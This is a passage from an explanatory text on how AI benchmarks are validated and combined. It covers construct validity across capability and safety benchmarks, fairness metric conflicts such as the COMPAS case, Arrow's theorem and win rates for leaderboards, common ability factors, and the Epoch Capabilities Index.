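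Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same numbers, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as the two methods. Comprehension and vocabulary now showed some validity, but memory did not. Whether something counts as a trait or a method therefore depends on what the tester wants to measure.

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how models describe themselves in a questionnaire with how they respond to prompts meant to bring out the same traits, and reports a gap between the two. The study relies mainly on people to rate the responses. It treats LLM judges as secondary because they also work with text and may share the tested models' biases.

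### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of which test capabilities and 39 safety. The models range from ones with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models, and ten are closed commercial models.

Nobody designed these benchmarks as a set, so the researchers had no matrix in which every method measures every construct. They also had no validated benchmark to use as a standard. Instead, they grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and compared whole groups. This produced four capability constructs (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety constructs, including bias, ethics, refusal of harmful requests, and over-refusal (refusing harmless ones). The groups are broad, and "reasoning"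 alone includes grade-school arithmetic, law-school admission questions and filling gaps in tables of data.

Eight benchmarks were excluded because they ranked models unreliably. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. Scores on the other four seemed to depend on whether a model wrote its answer in the expected form. In one of these, bAbI, the prompt specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

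Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. For 37 with right-or-wrong answers, they also used the one-parameter model from item response theory. They fitted it to each pair of benchmarks once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them using AUC, the probability that the fitted model assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities hardly raise the AUC, a single ability describes both benchmarks about as well.

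| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability construct | 0.012 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One unsafe behaviour, one capability | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety construct | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

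Capability benchmarks with the same label tended to rank models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. The average correlation between benchmarks of the same construct was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. The item-level results are consistent with this (0.012 against 0.032), although both gains are small in absolute terms. For refusal, safety detection and bias, correlations were often near zero or negative. A model's good score on one bias benchmark is therefore little reason to expect a good score on another.

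The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Excluding summarization, benchmarks with different labels correlated on average as strongly as benchmarks with the same label. At the item level, a single ability described a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark about as well as it did two reasoning benchmarks. As with Thorndike's social intelligence test, the results give little evidence that each benchmark measures the particular ability it is named after.

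Reasoning and knowledge can be different abilities even if scores on them correlate. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly because both increase with age. Language models differ in size and training much as children differ in age, and a larger model is usually better at most things. Kearns tested this explanation on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict. Size thus accounts for only some of the agreement. The rest could reflect better training data as well as a general ability, because the number of parameters is a crude measure of how much went into a model. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for model size and list this as a limitation.

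Some safety benchmarks also seem to measure capability. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, in absolute value, with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety constructs. The average difference was only 0.04, so the rankings alone are weak evidence, but the item-level results for ethics and unsafe behaviour are close to those for pairs of capability benchmarks. This is unsurprising for WMDP, an unsafe-behaviour benchmark that tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, because a model that knows more science will tend to know more of that too.

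The tests of refusal and over-refusal behaved as their makers had hoped. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so their scores on the two constructs moved in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.42. A developer who looked only at refusal could mistake a model that refuses nearly everything for a safe one. But the gain of 0.062 in the table probably overstates how separate the two constructs are, because a statistical model with a single ability that raises every score cannot fit two tests that move in opposite directions, even if one trait, such as caution, drives both.

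Desai and colleagues repeated their main analyses separately on models released before October 2024 and on later ones. Eight of nine results held in both halves, and the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38 versus 0.21). The ninth result was in the same direction but was too uncertain to confirm with only half the models.

### The influence of the scoring method

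Scores can also agree because they come from the same method. Desai and colleagues tested this with benchmarks that report gender bias and race bias separately. If these scores measured the two kinds of bias, gender bias on one benchmark should correlate with gender bias on another. Instead, the scores agreed mainly within each benchmark. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. A model's prejudice about both gender and race could explain the agreement within a benchmark, but not the poor agreement between tests of gender bias.

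The researchers next used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to estimate how much more strongly two benchmarks correlate when they share a score format and when they share a construct. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for construct. With only two formats, LLM-judged and everything else, it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for construct.

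The second result is less striking than it looks because, among these benchmarks, LLM judges grade only refusal, and they grade every refusal benchmark except one. Comparing LLM judges with other formats is therefore almost the same as comparing refusal with capabilities, and a regression can hardly separate the two. The exception, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, does rank models more like the multiple-choice capability benchmarks than like other refusal tests, but its item-level results are less clear. It correlates at 0.50 with the law-school questions, yet fitting separate abilities raises the AUC for that pair by 0.030, well above the usual gain for a safety and a capability benchmark. A full Campbell–Fiske matrix, in which LLM judges graded some reasoning tests and several refusal tests were multiple-choice, would settle the matter.

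Even without such a matrix, there is good reason to suspect that shared methods inflate agreement between benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks score at least some answers by exact match and about four in ten reuse material from earlier benchmarks. Two benchmarks with overlapping questions and the same scoring rule are nearly the same test, so a high correlation between them is better evidence of reliability than of validity.

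### A bias test that tracks reasoning

The same approach can test a single benchmark. BBQ presents short social situations and asks questions about them. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The text doesn't include that information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also just be bad at identifying questions that have no answer.

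An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues had found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated with reasoning scores, so Desai and colleagues tested whether it tracked reasoning more closely than bias. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a check, they ran the same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. It correlated more strongly with benchmarks sharing its label than with benchmarks for any of three capabilities, by at least 0.52.

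The bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any of them might look closer to some other group, which makes the 0.15 weaker evidence. The wording of the questions still makes the reasoning explanation plausible. Of the bias benchmarks that Desai and colleagues checked, only BBQ appeared in the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. If accuracy mostly reflects reasoning, it would have improved as the models became more capable, whether or not they became less prejudiced.

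### Constructs with several parts

Low agreement does not always count against a test. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone. The signs need not correlate, because they are not meant to measure the same thing. If a baby has a good heart rate and poor muscle tone, that is no evidence that either was measured wrongly.

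Desai and colleagues raise this example, and they do not conclude from the weak correlations that safety benchmarks are badly made. What counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting. A model may treat men and women alike when it judges loan applications and still write stereotyped stories, so good tests of these two tasks would disagree. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmark articles describe their construct as having several components, so the Apgar case may be typical.

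The reply works only if evaluators treat each benchmark as a measure of one component. A developer who publishes a single bias benchmark as evidence about bias is doing something like reporting a baby's heart rate as its Apgar score. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately, which would at least show readers which ones are missing. The reply also doesn't address the problem with capability benchmarks, which is that tests of supposedly different things agree too much.

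### Two fairness metrics in conflict

Some metrics would disagree even if evaluators could measure everything perfectly. The best-known case involves COMPAS, a tool that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the rating meant the same for both groups because similar shares of high-risk Black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

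Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be correct and that one followed from the other. Four quantities describe how such a tool performs in a group. The base rate p is the share of people who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of those rated high-risk who reoffend. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk. They always satisfy:

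FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the share of non-reoffenders, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

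| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as one in the other group, although a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders. Testing a million people would only make the estimates of the two false-positive rates, 0.20 and 0.05, more precise. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that a tool that predicted perfectly would avoid the conflict, since its false-positive rate would be zero in every group. Equal base rates would also remove the conflict. In Chouldechova's data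 on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Someone therefore has to choose which equality to give up. Equalizing both the PPVs and the false-positive rates would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. With one threshold for everyone, the false-positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold for the second group raised its false-positive rate to 26.9% and brought its false-negative rate close to the first group's. But by Chouldechova's formula, its PPV would drop from 68.5% to about 54%, so a high-risk rating would be correct considerably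 less often in that group.

These metrics reflect different ideas of fairness. A judge interpreting a rating will care about the PPV, while a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false-positive rate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that the false-positive rate is a poor guide to how well a group is treated. If more low-risk people enter the group, the rate falls, even though the courts detain the same number of people who would not have reoffended.

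Demographic parity, another common metric, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. In the table, it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Unlike the conflict over false positives, this gap would remain even with perfect predictions, because the groups differ in how many people reoffend. DecodingTrust-Fair, one of the bias benchmarks that Desai and colleagues examined, uses this metric. Models must predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the benchmark penalises differences in predictions by sex or race. A model that reflects actual income inequality more accurately may therefore score worse, which would explain why the benchmark correlates negatively with knowledge tests.

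The formula holds exactly for whatever outcome the evaluator counts, but that outcome may be a proxy. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data cover only the people who were caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, comparisons between the groups may be misleading, whether they use error rates, as ProPublica did, or the PPV, as Northpointe did.

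## What happens when scores on many tasks are combined

Diaz and Madaio use search engines to explain why a single system may need several metrics. Someone looking for their bank's login page wants one result, ideally at the top of the list. A suitable metric is reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. Recall, the share of all the relevant papers that the engine finds, suits someone writing a literature review, who wants every relevant paper and cares much less about the order.

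Suppose one search engine puts the right page first but finds only 20% of the relevant papers, while another puts the right page third and finds 90%. Their reciprocal ranks are 1 and 0.33, and their recalls are 0.2 and 0.9. Averaging the two metrics gives 0.60 and 0.62, so the engines look almost equally good, although most users would strongly prefer one of them. Metrics for different subtasks don't always conflict this badly, but large benchmarks combine dozens of tasks, and the rule for combining the scores can determine which model comes first.

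### Reducing several goals to one

Diaz and Madaio doubt that one number can always represent several, and they cite a result about reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a single reward can replace several. They proved that this works only if the overall goal amounts to a weighted sum of the original rewards:

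R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Many sensible goals don't have this form. A developer may want to maximise the lowest of several rewards, to meet as many minimum standards as possible, or to maximise speed once accuracy has reached a set level. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward ranks all strategies the way these goals do. For example, if a system aims to maximise the lower of two reward totals and can earn one unit of either reward at each step, its best choice depends on which reward it has collected less of so far. The rewards in the theorem depend only on the current situation and action, so they can't reflect this history.

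The result limits training more than evaluation. An evaluator can rank models by their worst score once the tests are over. Skalse and Abate also require the single reward to rank all strategies in the correct order. If the reward only has to make one chosen strategy the best, they show that a suitable reward exists whenever that strategy always takes the same action in the same situation. For benchmarks, some sensible goals still can't be expressed as a weighted average of scores, whatever the weights.

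### Averages and win rates

Most benchmarks with many tasks combine them in one of two ways. BIG-bench averages each model's accuracy over the tasks. HELM, another large suite, uses a win rate, which counts how often a model ranks above another model on a task. With m models and n tasks:

average score = (sum of the model's scores) / n

win rate = (number of times the model ranks above another) / (m × n)

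Average score and number of tasks won can rank models differently, even with only two models and three tasks. If model A scores 71, 84 and 40 and model B scores 70, 82 and 60, B has the higher average (70.7 against 65), but A wins on two of the three tasks.

When scores are averaged, the tasks on which models differ most have the most influence on the ranking. If scores spread over 40 points on one task and over 4 on another, the first has roughly ten times the influence, although nobody chose that weighting. Averages over groups of people behave the same way. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes other hidden weights. Tasks with more room for improvement count for more, and so does any material that several tasks share. Two of the 19 tasks in VTAB, a computer-vision benchmark, use the same images, so those images count twice. On a few Atari games, AI players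 score orders of magnitude higher than humans, and these games dominate the mean. Researchers have increasingly reported the median instead.

A win rate removes the differences in spread between tasks, but it counts a lead of a tenth of a point as much as a lead of 40 points. How much an improvement raises a model's win rate also depends on how many other models have scores between its old score and its new one.

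The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the formula for combining their scores. Dehghani and colleagues took 55 language models with scores on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and ranked them by their average on every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one design, so some of the gaps were probably small enough for chance to reverse. But the winner also depended on the choice of tasks in Long Range Arena, which compared eleven models on long inputs. The overall winner came first on none of the five tasks that the researchers list separately. Leaving out one task made another model the winner, and leaving out a different task made a third model the winner.

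Dehghani and colleagues use the term "benchmark lottery" because a method may look superior partly because its strengths match the tasks in the benchmark that researchers have settled on. They also point out that an average favours models without serious weaknesses, but a practitioner may need a model for only one of the tasks.

### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can combine people's rankings of three or more options while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied the theorem to AI by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. In their version, no rule that uses only each task's ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

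- Non-dictatorship: no single task settles the overall order of every pair of models regardless of the other tasks.
- Pareto efficiency: a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two.
- Universality: the rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

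Win rates meet the first two conditions but not the third, because they depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, then add a fourth model.

| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after adding model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models compared on nine tasks, model 1 ranks above model 2 on six tasks and above model 3 on four, so its win rate is 10/27. Model 2 ranks above model 1 on three tasks and above model 3 on seven, so its win rate is also 10/27. Model 3 has 7/27. When model 4 is added, model 2 beats it on all nine tasks, but model 1 beats it on only six. The new win rates are 16/36 for model 1, 19/36 for model 2 and 9/36 for model 3. (The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, which doesn't affect the order.) Model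 2 now leads model 1, although the original three models rank in the same order on every task as before and model 1 still does better than model 2 on six of the nine.

Comparing models two at a time would avoid this problem, since model 4 doesn't affect the comparison between models 1 and 2. But model 1 beats model 2 on most tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on most tasks, and model 3 beats model 1 on most tasks. These results form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

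Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the scores themselves, and adding a model doesn't change the scores of the others. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) tested several rules on SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE by starting with two random models and adding others one at a time. Under the average, the additions never changed the order of the earlier models. The Borda count awards points by rank and, if there are no ties, orders models exactly as the win rate does. Under this rule, additions changed the order about eight times per run on GLUE and five times on SuperGLUE.

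### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how unstable real benchmarks are, which Arrow's theorem can't show. They first needed a measure of how much the tasks disagree, which they call diversity:

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Each model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all the tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically, and close to 1 if the rankings look random. In the nine-task example, the rank totals of the first three models are 17, 17 and 20, so S is 6 and diversity is 0.96, which is near the maximum.

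Sensitivity is how far the ranking can move after a change that should not matter. For rankings based on win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added others from the remaining four-fifths. For averages, they simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's expected score towards chance, which narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. In both cases, an algorithm searched for the changes that disturbed the ranking most.

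Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity for seven benchmarks that use averages and eleven that use win rates. The more diverse benchmarks tended to be more sensitive. Among the benchmarks that use averages, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs of models that switched order and at 0.77 with the largest move by any single model. The correlations were weaker among the benchmarks that use win rates, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores. Their charts include two artificial benchmarks, one with random scores and one that repeats a single task, and these extreme cases probably strengthen the correlations.

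| Score-based benchmark | Models | Diversity | Pairs in reversed order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |

These are close to worst cases. The algorithm could randomise 99% or more of the answers for a task, which almost removes the task from the average, so it was in effect choosing new weights for the tasks. But fairly mild changes also had large effects, even though few people would call the weights before or after them unreasonable. When the algorithm had to leave at least half of each task's answers alone, which is like giving some tasks up to twice the weight of others, 13% of pairs on OpenLLM still switched order and one model moved about 45 places.

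Among the rank-based benchmarks, more than half had a model that moved by at least half the length of the ranking, but this can mean a move of only two places. Seven of the eleven benchmarks come from one suite with 26 models, so a ranking of the top fifth contains about five.

The trade-off arises partly because the choice of weights can change the overall ranking only if the models rank in different orders on different tasks. Adding varied tasks to cover more of a construct therefore usually makes the ranking depend more on the weights.

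Later work found that win rates are harder to rig than averages. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would need to include in a model's training data to put it at the top. On the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models, the median number was 22 under the win rate, 13 under the average, and 12 under both the median score and pairwise majority. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, it was 44.5 under the win rate and 16 under the average.

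The reason is probably that the best models' win rates are close to 100% while their average scores are not. Suppose the leader averages 70% accuracy and beats 97% of its rivals on a typical task, while another model averages 50% and beats half of them. If the weaker model gets a perfect score on every task it trains on, it must train on about 40% of the tasks to overtake the leader on average accuracy, but about 94% to overtake it on win rate. Choosing a rule is therefore a trade-off, because the win rate is fairly resistant to this kind of cheating but vulnerable when new models are added.

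### When a consistent ranking is possible

Arrow's fourth condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may never produce the ones that cause problems. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, therefore looked for patterns that guarantee a consistent result when the majority of rankings decides which model in each pair places higher. These rankings come from different metrics, such as accuracy and speed, applied to the same task, rather than from different tasks.

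They identify three such patterns. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are from its top model in either direction. Rankings are group-separable if any three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other. In the third pattern, any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. With an odd number of metrics in the first two patterns, or any number in the third, majority comparisons give a ranking without cycles that meets Arrow's first three conditions.

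One MMLU subject, Human Aging, illustrates the first pattern. Of three models, GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and GPT-4-0613 gave the shortest answers. The rankings on all three metrics fit a line with GPT-4-0613 in the middle, and that model beats each of the others on two of the three metrics. The nine-task example has no such line, because each of its three models comes last on some task, and the middle model in a line of three can never come last.

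Gordienko and colleagues searched for these patterns in 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held for all 57 MMLU subjects. Majority comparisons were free of cycles in 93.7% of individual cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. These figures somewhat overstate the consistency of real leaderboards, because 60 of the 83 sets of models had only three to five members and four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy. Cycles never occurred with three accuracy metrics, but they occurred in about 19% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

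The patterns were much rarer on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, where only 4 of 80 datasets had one. Majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking on 40 of the datasets, and on another 21 one model beat all the others. So someone who needs to choose only one model can often do so without a full ranking. But even a consistent ranking doesn't suit every user. On Human Aging, for example, a user who cares mainly about accuracy should choose GPT-4-1106 despite the majority result.

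### A few common factors

Aggregation is also much less of a problem if most tasks measure roughly the same thing, and a good deal of evidence suggests that they do. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that capability benchmarks with different labels agree about as well as those with the same label.

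Researchers summarise such agreement with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* applied it to 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Together the three captured about 97%.

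Within each model family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. A tenfold increase in computation added 0.52 to the component for Llama-2 models but only 0.13 for OPT models. The researchers concluded that families share the same few capabilities and differ in how efficiently they turn computation into them. They then used the components of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. A summary of simple benchmarks can therefore predict performance on a more complex task, although this prediction used several components, and programming ability was especially important.

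Other datasets show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variation, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so two tests can be almost uncorrelated even when the general pattern is strong.

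Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of benchmarks, including ones for video, games and operating a computer, and the first component captured only about half the variation in scores. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The second component was only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

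A common factor could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but only in the deep case would a high general score predict success on a task that developers haven't worked on. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent case.

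In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how much a single index leaves out, using the 96 recent models on a leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several tools. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, and release date predicted about half of the differences between models on that factor. Much of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore arise because newer models tend to be better at everything. Adjusting for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%, but with so few models the reduction could have been due to chance.

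The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, and the three factors also predicted the non-economic benchmarks slightly better than the average did. With methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

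Studies also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu describes one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and explains that the number depends heavily on the statistical rule used to decide which factors to keep. The evidence for a strong first factor is much firmer than for any particular list of abilities.

This only partly answers Zhang and Hardt. When one factor dominates, almost any reasonable set of weights will rank a strong new model above a weak old one. But people usually want to compare the best current models, which differ far less in general ability, so their order depends much more on the smaller factors and the choice of tasks.

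### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages are also a problem when benchmarks go out of date, because older models have no scores on the newest tests and newer models score close to 100% on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI developed from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts older and newer models on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, using models tested on more than one of them to link them.

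The index uses the two-parameter form of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of individual questions. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score is:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates these numbers together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or training computation. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

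An invented example shows how two models can be compared when they haven't taken all the same tests. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one, and a new model, tested only on the hard one, scores 50%. The old model's capability equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, because it scored 50% there. The hard benchmark is 22 points more difficult, because the old model scored 10% on it and σ(−2.2) is about 0.1. The new model scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 22 points above the old model's, and it should score about 90% on the easy benchmark.

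The calculation again assumes that a single ability lies behind every score, and Epoch AI's fit treats departures from this pattern as random noise. However, Claude models do better than expected on several agentic benchmarks at once, which suggests that some departures are systematic. If so, the index depends partly on how many agentic benchmarks it includes, and its 90% intervals may be too narrow. As with win rates, new models and results can also shift a model's score when its own data haven't changed, though Epoch AI expects these shifts to be slight.

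Epoch AI set the arbitrary ECI scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A model with an ECI score of 174 would not be 16% more capable than GPT-5, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Differences between scores do have a meaning within the statistical model. If one model has an ECI score of 169 and another has 174, the weaker model should get 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 169. The stronger one should get about 60% if the benchmark's slope is 0.08, as for the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, and about 74% if it is 0.21, as for the original ARC-AGI.

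The gap would be hard to see on those two benchmarks, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. The formula predicts scores of about 87% and 91% on WeirdML, and more than 99% for both models on ARC-AGI. The ranking of very strong models therefore depends on the benchmarks that are still hard for them.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is good at any particular task. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may have a low ECI score and still be excellent in its own field, and that developers can raise a model's score by optimising for the benchmarks. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are a better guide for someone who needs one of these abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers to the scale and measures four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for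 people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both.

The most ambitious use of the index is to measure the pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents the method as a way to detect sudden accelerations, and Epoch AI holds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is mathematically correct. Stretching the upper part of the scale and changing the shape of σ to match would fit the scores just as well and keep the models in the same order, but progress would appear to speed up. An acceleration in the ECI would be much more convincing if it also appeared in the length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates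 AI systems. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length.

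## Why test scores and results in use differ

A capability index can combine dozens of benchmarks that involve no users. Developers can only find out whether a model helps people by letting people use it, which is slow, expensive and sometimes risky. So they evaluate models in stages, starting with the cheapest metrics.

### What each stage adds

Offline evaluation runs a model on a fixed dataset, usually labelled by annotators with the correct answers. Online evaluation measures how people behave when they use a live system. Diaz and Madaio consider this behaviour a more accurate measure of quality, but a bad model in a live product can harm users or drive them away. Testing on labelled data is quick and doesn't expose the public to harmful outputs, though annotators may still see them. Developers therefore test many models offline and release only a few to users.

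| Stage | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test | Known answers for a fixed set of cases | Annotators, and guidelines for them |
| Behaviour logs | Real users and the requests they actually make | A working product, and the risk of bad outputs reaching people |
| Randomised experiment | A fair comparison with the old system, or with no system | Often weeks of testing, with some users getting the worse version |
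| Later outcomes | Consequences, such as whether a guest was happy with a hotel | Delays of up to months, during which much else can change |

Later stages of evaluation still rely on proxies. Copilot's acceptance rate, for example, is an online metric but only a weak proxy for usefulness. Companies run A/B tests because logs can't show what the same people would have done with a different system. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), these tests typically take weeks, and their results often correlate weakly or not at all with offline comparisons.

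Academic researchers can rarely choose live tests over offline ones. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, expect the field to keep relying on offline tests because outsiders can't check companies' live tests. They add that flawed set-ups are common because later papers copy them from earlier ones.

### Better predictions without cheaper sales

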